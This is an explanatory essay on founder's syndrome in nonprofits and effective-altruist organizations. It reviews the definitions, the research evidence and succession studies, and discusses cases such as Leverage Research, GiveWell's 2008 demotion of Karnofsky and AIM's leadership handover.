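# Founder's Syndrome and Its Diagnosis in Effective-Altruist Organizations and AI Companies

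## What is founder's syndrome, and how does it arise?

Founder's syndrome is the harm that a founder's disproportionate and lasting personal control does to an organization's governance, growth or succession (the replacement of its leader). The term is a popular label used in the literature on nonprofit management, not a medical diagnosis. Kislenko, in *Dismantling founder's syndrome* (2022), illustrates it with Nina Hudson, a composite character who founded a well-known charity and still runs it. After a speech to funders, as donations start to arrive, Hudson turns to a phone full of emails awaiting her approval. Nobody else in the charity may decide anything, whatever their title, so even a few lines of text must wait for her. Board members see only what she wants them to see. She lets outsiders believe that she is preparing colleagues to step up, but inside the charity she resists any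 attempt to write a succession plan.

Definitions of founder's syndrome differ in how much psychology they include. The *Founder Leadership Research Project* at Kellogg College, Oxford, led by the social psychologist Kislenko, describes founders who keep so much control that they harm the organization, whether by slowing its growth or by causing it to fail. Kislenko's 2021 doctoral thesis starts from motive, defining the syndrome as one in which the founder is driven mainly by a need to control and uses dominance to defend a position at the top. *Good Governance and Leadership in Founder-led Organizations* (Barr and Kislenko, 2025) repeats this definition. The definition based on harm is easier to apply, because a board can find out whether decisions are held up waiting for the founder much more easily than it can establish what drives the founder.

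The board consists of the directors who legally govern an organization. It sets the organization's direction, oversees its money, and appoints and, if necessary, dismisses the chief executive, who runs the organization day to day (many nonprofits say "executive director"). In *Avoiding founder's syndrome through good governance*, Kislenko and Barr (2025), who write for Canadian nonprofits, stress that this authority belongs only to the board as a whole, not to any single director, even one who founded the organization. Each director owes the organization three legal duties: to take the care a reasonable person would take, to put its interests above personal ones, and to keep it within the law and its own mission. Kislenko and Barr point out that these do not include a duty to the founder.

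Shareholders are a further check on a company's chief executive. If they lose money under the chief executive, they can vote out the directors, sell their shares or accept an offer from a buyer who will change the management, though a founder who holds most of the votes escapes this check. A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may not pay its surplus to private owners, nobody can buy control of it on a market, and the people it serves usually pay nothing, so they cannot put pressure on it by buying elsewhere. Some nonprofits have members who elect the directors, but in many the sitting directors choose new ones. Apart from donors, who can stop giving, and regulators, who can step in when someone breaks the law, only the board can restrain a nonprofit's chief executive.

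Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The name also covers the organizations its members have built, and the movement works largely through nonprofits. Members compare causes and charities by how much good a given amount of money or work does, in fields that include global health, farmed animal welfare and the risks of advanced AI. Most EA organizations are young, so their founders are often still in charge or closely involved.

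### How control builds up

Formal power comes from law, bylaws, shares or office, and in a nonprofit the board holds most of it. Founder's syndrome depends mainly on informal power, which comes from loyalty, reputation, relationships or control of information. A founder usually gains informal power in ways that make sense at the time.

A founder's hold on an organization begins with choosing its board. A Canadian nonprofit needs at least three directors before it can incorporate, and the obvious people to ask are friends. One founder Kislenko interviewed had a spouse as the first board chair. Another said that boards ordinarily choose chief executives, but "founders choose boards." Occasionally the founder also has formal control. Gail O'Brien, who wrote a foreword to the guide, became a board chair and then found that the founder was the organization's only legal member, which took away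 much of the board's proper authority. O'Brien spent two years on consultation, legal advice and negotiation before the organization had a board that could renew itself.

The first donors give because they trust the founder, and they continue to deal with the founder in person. A board that later considers dismissing the founder therefore has to consider how much income the charity would lose. The founder also makes the decisions, since at the start there is hardly anyone else to make them, and reports on them to the board. Directors of a small charity are mostly volunteers who meet a few times a year. If the founder is their only contact with the staff, they depend on the founder for information about the charity.

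As the organization grows to thirty employees and several programs, sending every decision through one person causes delays, and capable people leave because they cannot decide anything. Budgets, job descriptions and delegated authority would solve much of this. But the directors who could insist on them owe the founder their seats, the senior staff owe the founder their jobs, and the donors know nobody else. People are also reluctant to criticize the founder, which Kislenko and Barr compare to hesitating to correct a parent who seems to be mistreating a child. A former board chair told them how hard it was to discuss a founder's performance when everyone regarded the organization as the founder's own.

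Founder's syndrome can arise without bad intent. In a November 2025 interview with PANL Perspectives, a publication at Carleton University in Ottawa, Kislenko said the biggest finding of the Canadian research was that board members do not know what their job is. Well-meaning founders often do not know either. Barr added that some founders keep their directors ignorant on purpose. The two situations can look the same from outside but call for different remedies. Training may be enough where nobody knew the rules, but a founder who wants a weak board will probably resist efforts to strengthen it.

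Founder's syndrome most often becomes visible during succession. Kislenko and Barr describe founders who avoid the subject, and others who help write a plan that they have no intention of following. Even a founder who leaves office may keep informal power. The Texas Commission on the Arts' *Challenge of Founder’s Syndrome* tells of an opera company whose founder promised to stay for two weeks after her successor arrived. Four months later she was still coming in every day, and the company's lawyer eventually ordered her off the premises.

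### Privilege and the pedestal

*Toward an Understanding of Founder's Syndrome* (Block and Rosenberg, 2002), which also reports a survey of nonprofits in Colorado, approaches the subject through power and privilege. It takes its vocabulary from the management writer Peter Block, a different person from the paper's co-author, Stephen Block. Privilege here means a class structure within an organization's governance, in which some people's wishes count for more because of who they are. Self-interest means using power, through that privilege, to reach a goal that others may not share. Stewardship, its opposite, means treating power as something to use in the service of others.

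The theory explains how a founder can dominate a board without breaking a rule. If the directors review every other employee once a year but never review the founder, the founder has a privilege that no bylaw grants. The theory also treats the problem as part of a relationship, so directors who defer to the founder contribute to it. Its weak point is its reliance on a goal that others may not share. Founders and boards disagree for many reasons, and sometimes the founder is right. Disagreement and privilege together show that a founder can prevail, but not that the organization suffers as a result.

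Kislenko's account has more parts and needs more evidence to support it. In it, the founder cares above all about being seen as a founder and gathers an inner circle of people who have been there from the beginning. These people hold senior titles, often more because of long devotion than skill in the area they run, and they could lose money or reputation if the founder's reputation suffers. They therefore help prepare what the board receives. One employee learned of this only when somebody sent the board a document by mistake and the founder was furious. Funders receive even less information than the board, and neither group is likely to ask hard questions about things it has never heard of.

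Kislenko uses the term "founder pedestal" for the employees, directors, funders and members of the public who surround the inner circle and protect the founder's image. The pedestal forms without anyone planning it as the founder's reputation becomes established. These people oppose anyone whose reputation threatens to outshine the founder's, however loyal that person has been. The pedestal also helps to explain why succession fails, since an organization that has presented itself for years as one person's work has trouble presenting anyone else as its leader. A former employee of one such organization expected it to die slowly without its founder.

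### The interviews behind the account

Kislenko based this account on interviews with founders and employees of founder-run organizations in 16 countries. She does not report how many people she interviewed or how she chose them. Such interviews are a good way to learn how founder's syndrome works inside an organization. They revealed the document that went to the board by accident, which a survey would not have found, and a director who reads about it knows what to look for.

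Employees' accounts cannot establish how common the syndrome is, or that founders cause it. That would take a comparison with similar organizations under other leaders, where employees might describe the same secretive bosses and loyal deputies. Kislenko also writes that founders with the syndrome often have narcissistic tendencies. An employee's description of a boss who craves praise is evidence of how the boss comes across at work, but it cannot replace a psychological assessment.

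The later Canadian study gives a fuller description but has the same gap. Between November 2022 and November 2023, Kislenko conducted 34 interviews at 21 nonprofits, speaking with the founder, the board chair and, where possible, other directors. Interviewing both founders and board members is an improvement. Barr and Kislenko report that half of the founders had the characteristics of the syndrome. But all 21 organizations still had their founders in charge, and all had responded to an invitation sent through the network of Imagine Canada, a charity that supports other charities. Founders who guard information may have declined to take part, and worried board chairs may have been keen to participate. The figure of one half therefore cannot serve as an estimate for nonprofits in general.

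The same caution applies when Kislenko treats the mission itself as a warning sign. She argues that founders who use an organization for personal ends choose unobjectionable missions that can't be completed, such as world peace or ending global poverty. A goal that is never reached keeps the founder indispensable, and failure is hard to prove when progress is hard to measure. Kislenko adds that lofty goals do not always mean a founder-run nonprofit has the syndrome, but she advises taking a second look when a mission contains no specific results for the community.

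That caveat matters a good deal, because interviews without a comparison group cannot show whether grand missions are more common in charities with the syndrome than in healthy ones. If nine in ten of both had grand missions, the sign would not help a donor tell them apart. Effective altruists choose large problems on purpose, and global poverty is one of their main causes, so a test based on grandeur alone would flag much of the movement. The part about specific results is more useful, because a charity with an enormous aim can still set goals that outsiders can see it miss, such as the number of malaria nets it hands out.

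### Strong leaders, long tenures and founder mode

Elizabeth Schmidt, writing in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Rediagnosing Founder’s Syndrome* (2013), found that authors apply the label when they see one or more of four symptoms:

- grandiosity, in which the organization exists to serve the founder's ego or pocketbook;
- failure to delegate;
- failed succession, when the founder cannot hand over smoothly to a new leader;
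- rigid attachment to the founder's first vision of the organization.

Schmidt drew up the list to argue against the label, and one of her examples shows that the symptoms have little to do with founding. She writes that most accounts of the mid-2000s crisis at the Smithsonian Institution portray its head, Lawrence Small, as grandiose and unable to delegate. Small did not found the Smithsonian, and long tenure cannot explain his behavior either, since by those accounts he was imperious as soon as he took over.

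Some authors respond by widening the term. *When Founder's Syndrome Is Used for Personal Gain* (2021) applies it to a charismatic nonprofit director who was not a founder but had as much authority as one, because the board saw no need to check a man who had brought so much growth. The cases are similar, but a term that covers every executive with too much power no longer describes anything specific to founders. Founders receive from the first day the deference that a long-serving director has to earn over years, because they chose the board and conceived the mission, and many colleagues feel that the organization is in some sense the founder's property.

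Ordinary strong leadership differs from founder's syndrome in its results and often in its timing. Barr and Kislenko accept that a founder may have to make every decision in the earliest stage, because there are no staff to delegate to. This becomes a problem when the founder keeps doing it after the organization has changed. A forceful founder whose board can still refuse a proposal, and who has a workable succession plan, may be tiring to work for but do the organization no harm.

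Some people in Silicon Valley regard the same behavior as a strength. On September 1, 2024, Paul Graham, cofounder of the startup investor Y Combinator, published an essay on "founder mode," and Ma (2024), in *Startup guru Paul Graham eviscerates Silicon Valley’s conventional wisdom about founders*, reported the stir it caused the same day. Graham had heard Brian Chesky, the cofounder and chief executive of Airbnb, say that the usual advice to hire good people and give them room had worked badly at his company. Graham concluded that founders should stay involved in the details and deal directly with employees several levels below them. He admitted that nobody yet knew exactly what founder mode was, and predicted that founders who could not delegate even what they should would use it as an excuse.

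Chesky returned to the subject in a November 2026 podcast interview, saying that after he took a more hands-on role, almost all of his executives eventually left or did not want to work for him (Sataua, 2026, *Brian Chesky embraced 'founder mode.' Almost his entire executive team left*, Fortune). Fortune's headline framed the departures as a drawback, but Chesky named no financial loss and did not call the change a mistake. He had been looking for ten people willing to try his way. The damage he described came from the earlier period, when he deferred to experienced executives who then left, and whose decisions could take five or ten years to fix.

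The business figures are not enough to tell who is right. Chesky began the change in 2020, when the pandemic had cut Airbnb's revenue by 72 percent. *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky says AI writes 60% of its code* (Glodek, 2026) reports that revenue had reached $3.6 billion by the second quarter of 2026. Airbnb would have recovered with travel under almost any management, so founder mode explains only some unknown part of the rise.

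Chesky also told the podcast that staying in every detail indefinitely is not sustainable, a limit that Graham's admirers tend to leave out. He gave the example of a press release that he took through roughly 70 drafts to teach a standard, after which he could step back. His general rule is to start in the details, build trust and then let go. It is less clear how far he has let go. In August 2025, five years into the change, he said he treated about 50 employees as direct reports, and a year later he was still recommending founder mode to companies that adopt AI. Kislenko and Barr list high staff turnover as an indicator, and the loss of nearly a whole executive team seems to qualify. However, neither Fortune article reports damage to Airbnb's growth, board oversight or succession plans, and without some such damage Chesky's case does not meet the definition.

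## Does the evidence support it, and what would justify a diagnosis?

Researchers can only show that founders harm their organizations more often than other leaders do by comparing the two, and hardly any have done so for nonprofits. Block and Rosenberg asked Colorado nonprofits about their governance practices and attitudes, then compared founder-led organizations with the rest. When Schmidt reviewed the literature for Nonprofit Quarterly in 2013, theirs was the only study she had found that looked for empirical evidence of founder's syndrome in nonprofits. She did not mention *Founders' syndrome in women's nonprofit organizations* (English and Peters, 2011), a qualitative study of the syndrome's impact in ten feminist nonprofits. Ten organizations are too few to show how common the syndrome is.

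### The Colorado survey

Some of the Colorado results fit the usual story about founders. Board members had term limits in 31 percent of founder-led organizations, compared with 49 percent of the others. Boards met at least quarterly in 80 percent of founder-led organizations and 87 percent of the others. About three-quarters of respondents in each group thought either the chief executive or the board chair had the most influence in a board meeting, but those in founder-led organizations more often picked the chief executive.

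Other results do not fit the theory of founder's syndrome. Founder-led organizations were more likely to have full attendance at board meetings and to send out the agenda in advance. They were also more likely to have reviewed their mission in the past year, although the theory counts rigid attachment to the founder's first vision as a symptom. A review can end with everyone agreeing with the founder, and the board members who attend may be the founder's friends. But anyone who discounts the good results for these reasons should be as skeptical of the bad ones.

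Schmidt's summary gives the percentages without sample sizes or significance tests. The 18-point gap in term limits would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance with 50 organizations in each group, but would pass it easily with 100 in each. The seven-point gap in meetings would need more than 200 in each group to reach it.

The main problem, which a larger sample would not solve, is that the founder-led organizations tended to have smaller budgets. A charity with three employees has less need for formal rules than one with three hundred, whoever runs it. Suppose that 25 percent of small charities and 55 percent of large ones have term limits, and that founders make no difference. If four in five founder-led charities are small and four in five of the others are large, then 31 percent of the founder-led charities and 49 percent of the others will have term limits,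 exactly as in the survey. The assumed percentages are invented, but they show that size alone could produce the whole gap. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare charities of similar size, and preferably of similar age, since founders mostly run young organizations.

The survey also measured practices rather than harm. A founder may find it easier to dominate a board without term limits, but the lack of limits does not show that the charity lost money, staff or a successor as a result.

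### Schmidt's objections

Block and Rosenberg concluded that there was "considerable truth" in some of the stories about founder's syndrome. Schmidt thought the data did not support this and called the results inconclusive, which seems right given the difference in budgets.

She also objected that the symptoms appear where there is no founder, as with Lawrence Small at the Smithsonian. Bank of America had no successor ready when its president announced his retirement in 2009, and a 2010 Stanford survey found that slightly more than half of companies could not immediately name a new chief executive if they needed one. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Strong Boards: An Antidote to Founder Syndrome*, the executive coach and governance adviser Garry reports autocratic decisions, closed minds and ego in many nonprofit founders and in many of their successors as chief executive.

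This objection rules out diagnosing from symptoms alone, but it does not show that founders are no riskier than other leaders. Smoking causes lung cancer even though people who have never smoked also get it. Whether founders are riskier depends on whether the symptoms are more common or more severe under them, and neither Schmidt's examples nor Garry's impressions include a rate.

Schmidt worried most about how the diagnosis affects disagreements about mission. Once colleagues say that a founder has the syndrome, they can treat the founder's arguments as symptoms and stop answering them, even though the founder may be the only person who notices that the organization is drifting from its purpose. Schmidt traced the Smithsonian's troubles to its board's decision to hire Small to make it more businesslike. He guessed that James Smithson, whose bequest created the institution, would have objected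 and been accused of founder's syndrome.

Henry Lewis, a fundraising consultant on the other side, lends support to her worry. In his article *Founders Syndrome*, first published in 2002, he tells boards to deal with the problem quickly and decisively. But he also observes that when some directors stage a "coup," people call the old guard's resistance founder's syndrome too. If so, people can apply the label to anyone who opposes a change, good or bad.

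Schmidt's last objection is that founders can hardly defend themselves without displaying another symptom. Lewis allows for exceptions to his rules but says they are so rare that anyone who claims to be one is "most likely wrong." Cathy Barr told PANL Perspectives that many people with the syndrome do not know they have it. That may well be true, but it means that a founder's sincere denial cannot rule out the syndrome.

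A founder's denial is no evidence either way if founders are equally likely to deny the charge whether or not it is true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that colleagues accuse 100 founders, 30 of whom have the syndrome, and that 90 percent of founders deny it in either case. Then 27 founders who have the syndrome deny it, and so do 63 who don't. Of the 90 who deny it, 30 percent have the syndrome, the same share as among all the accused.

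Denial would be evidence only if founders with the syndrome denied it at a different rate from founders without it. If 30 percent of founders had the syndrome, and 90 percent of those with it and 70 percent of those without it denied having it, a founder who denied it would have about a 36 percent chance of having it. But a founder who admitted it would have only about a 13 percent chance, lower than that of a founder picked at random. Anyone who counts denial as evidence of the syndrome must therefore count a confession as evidence against it, which few of them would accept.

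FORVIS's *Dealing with Founder's Syndrome* (2022), a guide from an accounting firm, lists denial among "three classic symptoms," but mostly uses the word to mean a leader's refusal to accept that programs or leadership must change, rather than a refusal to accept the label. An outsider can check for that kind of denial. If the board shows a founder three years of falling attendance at a program, and the founder keeps it running without giving a reason, the board has evidence of denial that an argument over the label could not provide.

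Schmidt was less careful with her own alternative. She proposed dropping the concept and keeping founders with a workable vision in place until the whole organization had learned to think as they do. Her main example was Steve Jobs, whom Apple fired in 1985 and later took back. She only suspected that boards usually remove founders too early, and one famous success cannot show that they do.

### Should the founder leave completely?

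Boards that want a founder to step down often hear that the founder should keep no role in the organization. Lewis says the separation should be "total and final," because founders who return are unlikely to accept what has changed. Cases like that of the opera founder who kept coming in after her successor arrived make this advice persuasive.

*Making Founder Successions Work* (Tuomala, Yeh and Milway, 2018), a study for the Bridgespan Group, which advises nonprofits, tested the advice. Its random sample of 2,000 American nonprofits, all founded after 1975 and with revenue above $3 million, included 106 whose founders had handed over leadership between 2009 and 2015. A separate survey of directors and nonprofit leaders covered another 202 founder successions. The study also included non-founder chief executives who had led their organizations for more than ten years.

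The best results came when the founder stayed on in some role and the successor came from inside the organization:

| Outcome | Founder stays, insider succeeds | All other founder successions | Long-serving non-founder stays | Long-serving non-founder leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew faster than in a control group | 47% | 39% | 39% | 24% |
| Successor lasted more than three years | 73% | 65% | 80% | 64% |
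| Organization reported a successful transition | 88% | 69% | 87% | 67% |

These figures show that a succession can succeed when the founder stays, but not that keeping the founder helps, because boards choose which founders to keep. In the survey, 45 percent of founders stayed on in some role, 31 percent left amicably and 24 percent left involuntarily. Boards rarely ask a founder they have just dismissed to stay and advise, so the forced exits all fall into the comparison group, where they make up between a quarter and nearly half of the cases. Tuomala and colleagues say that these successions are the least likely to succeed, and that boards often waited for a crisis before acting.

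Including forced exits could have a large effect on the averages. Suppose they made up a third of the comparison group and 35 percent of them went well, against 86 percent of the rest. The group's overall success rate would then be 69 percent, as in the table, but excluding the forced exits would shrink the advantage of keeping the founder from 19 points to two. The one-third share and the 35 and 86 percent rates are hypothetical, but a comparison limited to amicable successions would have shown whether something like this happened.

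Tuomala and colleagues recommend a continuing role only where the founder genuinely wants the successor to succeed and the successor is willing to work with the founder. That is sensible advice, but successions that meet those conditions would probably have gone well anyway. Their headline comparison also combines a continuing role for the founder with the promotion of an insider. They report that internal successors are far less likely to fail in their first three years, so some of the benefit may come from promoting an insider.

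The revenue result is also statistically weak. If it rests on the 106 successions found through tax filings, the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance, even if the groups were equal in size. The gap in reported success is too large to dismiss as chance, but it depends on the judgment of people who may have arranged the succession themselves.

The interviews are more useful on how a founder can stay without undermining the successor. Wendy Kopp founded Teach For America and became its board chair when she left to run its international counterpart. She wanted to mentor her two successors, but the chair is in effect the chief executive's boss, and she risked looking like an overbearing founder whenever she asserted herself. She concluded that she should not have become chair.

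At Right To Play, a children's charity in Toronto, the founder Johann Koss and his successor Kevin Frey signed an agreement that gave Frey authority over the staff and left Koss responsible for donors and partners. Disputes would go to the board chair, then to a committee, then to the full board, though none ever got that far. Old habits still returned when Koss came into the office, and staff found it hard when the two men had adjacent rooms. Koss eventually gave up his. Having two bosses is dangerous, as the clean-break school argues, but this arrangement suggests that a board can reduce the danger without making the founder leave.

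Barr and Kislenko take a middle position in their 2025 guide. They recommend that the board choose the successor, with the founder advising on what the job requires but not sitting on the hiring committee. Once the handover is complete, the board can invite the founder back for important events. If a founder keeps putting off a succession plan, Barr and Kislenko suggest bringing in an outside consultant or coach. The advice follows from the board's legal role and probably does little harm, but their interviews cannot show that it works because none of the organizations had yet completed a handover.

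### What business research adds

Studies of companies have larger samples and better controls. *Are Founder CEOs Good Managers?* (Bennett, Lawrence and Sadun, 2017) draws on interviews with plant managers at more than 13,000 manufacturing firms in 32 countries. Without knowing a firm's financial results, the interviewers scored it from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as tracking performance and dealing with poor work. Firms owned and run by their founders averaged 2.5, against almost 3.0 for the rest. Differences in size, age, industry, workforce education and similar factors, along with quirks of the interviews, accounted for about 67 percent of the gap between firms in the same country. About a third of the gap remained after adjusting for these factors, a result the Colorado survey could not provide.

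Bennett and colleagues also followed firms over time. Scores rose at 167 founder-run firms that changed to another form of ownership, but not at 320 that stayed under their founders, nor on average at 738 other firms that changed owners. The largest gain came where the founder remained the main owner and an outsider took the top job, so the problem may be the founder's daily control rather than continued presence. These are correlations, though, since firms do not change hands at random. The scores also measure practices at factories with at least 50 employees, not at small charities.

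Selection bias can be strong enough to reverse a result. Startups that replace their founders do worse on a simple comparison, but investors may replace founders because a startup is already in trouble, as a summary at the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance explains. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, by Ewens and Marx, addresses this by using changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a rival. These changes affect the supply of outside executives, which makes it easier or harder for investors to replace a founder for reasons unrelated to the startup's performance. Measured this way, replacing founders improved performance. Charities have no venture capitalists to pick the replacement, so the finding may not apply to them. But the Bridgespan study has the same bias, because its troubled cases are also concentrated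 among the founders who left.

Replacing a founder does not guarantee better results either. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen, 2021) reports that, among 4,172 Danish startups, those that replaced their founders were much more likely to fail, but the ones that survived grew considerably faster.

Founders who keep control may also limit their company's growth. A startup needs investors and skilled people, who usually want some control in return. Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, found that among 6,130 American startups, those whose founder still controlled the board or served as chief executive were significantly less valuable. Low value may also explain some of the founders' continued control, since a founder whose company attracts no investors doesn't have to share control with them.

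Results for listed companies are more favorable to founders, at least at first. *Research: How Long Should a Founder Remain CEO?*, a study of more than 2,000 public companies, found that founder-led firms do better on average, but that the advantage disappears three years after they list their shares, and founders then reduce the firm's value. Using thirty years of data, Pardoe (2025) found that founders brought faster growth at companies listed in London. Selection can exaggerate founders' contribution because, as Fahlenbrach (2009) points out, a founder may stay on because the company's prospects are good. Together, the business studies make it plausible that founders' control becomes harmful as organizations grow, but they do not justify assuming that this is true of any particular founder.

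### Four checks before a diagnosis

A diagnosis therefore needs evidence about the particular organization. Four questions follow from the objections above:

1. Is the founder's control out of proportion to the office?
2. Is there harm that someone can trace to that control?
3. Would a non-founder in the same structure cause the harm too?
4. What observation would count against the diagnosis?

An assessor can judge whether a founder's power is disproportionate by comparing what the founder decides with what the bylaws and job description assign to a chief executive. The job includes setting priorities and hiring senior staff, but not choosing the directors who are supposed to supervise the founder or avoiding the annual review that everyone else gets. Formal power can be excessive too, as when a founder is a charity's only legal member. For a diagnosis, the control must also have lasted beyond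 the startup period.

Tracing harm means using dates and documents to follow a chain of events. If a charity lost a grant because a proposal waited six weeks for the founder's approval, and emails show a deputy had it ready on time, the link is clear. A missing term limit or an unhappy employee is a reason to look for harm, but doesn't count as harm for this diagnosis. A quarrel between founder and board is not enough either.

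The comparison with a non-founder is harder because nobody can rerun the organization's history under someone else, but what happens under a successor offers clues. If the next chief executive gets the same unquestioning board and causes the same delays, the structure is at fault, and a diagnosis of founder's syndrome would lead the board to replace the person without fixing the problem. If directors overrule the successor on matters where they always gave way to the founder, and the delays end, the founder's special standing probably mattered. Often both contribute. Bridgespan's figures for long-serving non-founders follow much the same pattern as those for founders, which is a reason for caution in attributing problems to founder status.

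The last question guards against a diagnosis that no behavior could refute. Kislenko and Barr count both a missing succession plan and an insincere one as signs of the syndrome, so if a board treats every plan as insincere, no plan the founder offers can count against the diagnosis. The board can avoid this by deciding beforehand what would change its mind. For example, it could decide to check whether, by June, the founder has handed over control of the budget and the directors have run the search for a successor without the founder in the room. If both have happened, the board should consider the diagnosis less likely, even if the founder complained throughout.

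## How well does it describe effective-altruist organizations?

People in effective altruism rarely apply the label "founder's syndrome" to their own organizations, though complaints about weak boards, conflicts of interest and powerful leaders are common on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and on LessWrong, a related site about reasoning and AI. One of the few explicit uses of the term is in *Is founder effects EA jargon*, a Forum thread about vocabulary that doesn't accuse any organization. One participant guessed that people in EA say "founder effects" when they mean founder's syndrome, but withdrew the guess after finding that the phrase's oldest use on the Forum explicitly referred to biology.

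### Founder effects

In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few individuals start a new population. Their genes are a small and partly random sample of the original population's, so a trait that was rare there can become common among their descendants by chance. Another participant in the thread said the term means much the same in EA. A few unusual people start a group, and it keeps some of their peculiarities as it grows, especially accidental ones. A liking for Harry Potter would be a founder effect, but a liking for abstract thinking would not, because one would expect it in such a group anyway.

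This can easily happen by chance. Suppose one person in ten has some harmless enthusiasm. A group with five randomly chosen founders has a 41 percent chance of including at least one enthusiast. If it does, enthusiasts make up at least 20 percent of the group, compared with 10 percent of the population. If new members join because they get on with the existing ones, the difference can last for decades.

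Founder's syndrome depends on power that a particular person still holds. A charity may have it if staff still wait for the founder's approval before buying basic software. A founder effect requires no control by anyone, may do no harm, and can outlast the founders. For example, a charity might keep its founder's preference for spreadsheets ten years after the founder left. Much of what people say about the lasting influence of EA's early members concerns culture, which a board can't fix by replacing a chief executive.

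### Boards with little reason to act

Holden Karnofsky cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and has sat on several boards, including OpenAI's. In *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* (2022), he argues that a job goes best when one person has the power to make decisions, enough time to understand them, clear responsibility for the result and something to lose if it goes badly. Nonprofit directors have the power, but they may spend only a few hours a year on the organization, it is often unclear which of them is responsible for what, and usually only the other directors can remove one who does the job badly. But in some national EA groups, including those in France, Norway and Germany, members elect the board every year or two.

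On this account, a hired chief executive could dominate inattentive directors just as a founder could. That is a reason to apply the third of the four checks, whether a non-founder would have caused the same harm. But Karnofsky also thinks that the board, not the chief executive, must control who sits on it, and founders have more influence over board membership than hired executives do because they usually choose the first directors.

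Karnofsky judges directors by whether they would get the chief executive replaced when, and only when, that would serve the mission. One reply to his essay describes boards that fail this test because they have promised never to replace the chief executive, or feel socially outranked. It recommends that such directors give their seats to people who would not feel that way. Karnofsky gives no real examples, since they would identify the organizations, so his essay is the informed opinion of someone who has seen many boards and cannot show how many EA boards would fail his test.

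Another reply is that a fair number of organizations begin as one person's mission, and that if that person leaves, each becomes a "zombie org that probably dies shortly." On this view, the board should support the founder and close the organization when its donors would want that. This is a serious objection to treating the lack of a successor as harm. A three-person research group built around one researcher's ideas may be worth funding for five years and then closing. But the prediction is convenient for founders, and it can be self-fulfilling. If a founder has never let anyone else run part of the organization, nobody can tell whether it would fail without them.

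The same reply points out that large donors also hold small charities to account. One EA example is Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that the charity Effective Ventures bought in April 2022 with £17 million from Open Philanthropy. According to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026), the charity decided to sell after its backers withdrew their support for using the house as an events venue. Donors can clearly force a decision that a board might have put off. But this donor had also funded the purchase, so its change of mind was more a correction than an independent check.

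### Control by default

A founder can end up in charge of everything important without wanting to dominate anyone. *Who sets my org's agenda?* (Davidmanheim, 2026) describes a board meeting at ALTER, a small research nonprofit that Davidmanheim founded. Most of the directors came, and they had looked at the papers and asked thoughtful questions. But they only reacted to the founder's plans and set no priorities of their own.

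Donors had not set the agenda either. They funded broad areas such as AI policy or biosecurity, but the founder had chosen which grants to apply for and which projects to pursue within each area. Davidmanheim calls the result "control by default," because the founder alone combined everybody's suggestions into a plan.

ALTER does not meet the definition of founder's syndrome on this evidence. Setting priorities is part of a chief executive's job, and the post reports no harm. Davidmanheim also argues that the right division of labor depends on the organization. In a research nonprofit the hard part is deciding which questions are worth asking, and the founder may be the best person to do that. A hospital has a stable mission and a lot to lose from mistakes, so its board and executives should have more say.

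Davidmanheim sees a risk that everyone will contribute and nobody will answer for the outcome. A commenter suggested asking the board to sign a document explicitly delegating strategy to the founder. Davidmanheim replied that the board had not caused the confusion and that setting the direction was certainly the founder's job. The suggestion is still good, because if the delegation expired after, say, two years, the directors would have to decide whether to renew it, and a founder's control could not continue merely because nobody had raised the subject.

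### Leverage Research

Leverage Research, a group with early ties to EA, is a much harder case. The philosopher Geoff Anders founded it in 2011 and led it until the original group broke up in 2019. Zoe Curzi, a former employee, alleged in an October 2021 essay that the group's psychological practices and hierarchy under Anders had harmed her and others. Other former members have described the same years more favorably.

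Anders's leadership lasted beyond the startup period. Chief executives ordinarily sit at the top of a hierarchy, so whether Anders had disproportionate power for the office depends on what the directors and senior staff could refuse. Curzi's allegations mainly concern harm to people, which may matter more than any damage to governance but does not by itself establish founder's syndrome. That would require evidence that Anders's control caused the group's failures of oversight or its breakup.

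One objection to blaming Anders is that it excuses the senior members who helped run the group, the directors who were legally responsible for it and the donors who paid for it. If a diagnosis lets them all blame the founder, they learn nothing that would stop them from supporting another such group. The objection is right about how people tend to use the label "founder's syndrome", but it applies less to Block and Rosenberg's theory, in which directors who defer to a founder are part of the problem.

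The comparison with a non-founder is especially difficult here because no successor took over the original group. Records showing that colleagues blocked a serious proposal by Anders would count against the diagnosis, while evidence from the time that directors approved things they privately opposed would support it. Recollections published years later are a weak substitute for such records. Founder's syndrome is a plausible description of Leverage, but this evidence does not establish it.

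### GiveWell in 2008

GiveWell's board faced a clearer test within about a year of the organization's founding. GiveWell acknowledges in its public list of mistakes that Karnofsky and his cofounder, Elie Hassenfeld, promoted GiveWell online without adequately disclosing their identities, and sometimes deliberately concealed them. After users of the forum MetaFilter exposed this, the board removed Karnofsky as executive director in January 2008, penalized both founders and published a recording of its meeting.

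The founders' conduct harmed GiveWell's reputation, a serious matter for an organization that asks charities to be transparent. But the board was able to punish them, and its public demotion of a founder is strong evidence that GiveWell did not have founder's syndrome.

The case has limits as a model. Outsiders discovered the deception, so it shows that the directors would act on bad news, but not that they could find it themselves. Karnofsky also returned to the top job later, which might mean that a founder's informal power survived the demotion, or that the board thought he had earned its trust again. The demotion alone doesn't settle which, but by demoting him, the board passed the test that he would propose for directors in 2022.

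### A planned succession at AIM

AIM (Ambitious Impact, formerly Charity Entrepreneurship) trains people to start charities and says it has launched more than 50. In March 2025 its cofounder Joey Savoie announced he would step down as chief executive on December 1 and join the board. His cofounder Karolina Sarek had made the same move in 2024. AIM said in its job advertisement that a new chief executive could propose "radical departures" from the default plan for 2026. After a public search with more than 100 applicants, AIM chose Samantha Kagel, who had run its charity-founding program for a year and a half.

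In *Founder vs. CEO*, Savoie explains the move partly by his fit for the job. In an organization of three to nine people, everyone reports to the founders, who also do much of the work. At about ten people, the founders need managers. Beyond twenty, the chief executive mostly maintains systems, which requires patience and delegation more than the speed and appetite for risk that help a founder. These thresholds come from one person's experience, but they give boards a rough idea of when to ask whether a founder's habits still suit the organization.

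Savoie adds that typically half of the founders of AIM's charities leave within five years, which makes it hard to argue that EA founders in general cling to office. But founder's syndrome can continue only where the founder stays, and the figure provides little evidence about the half who do.

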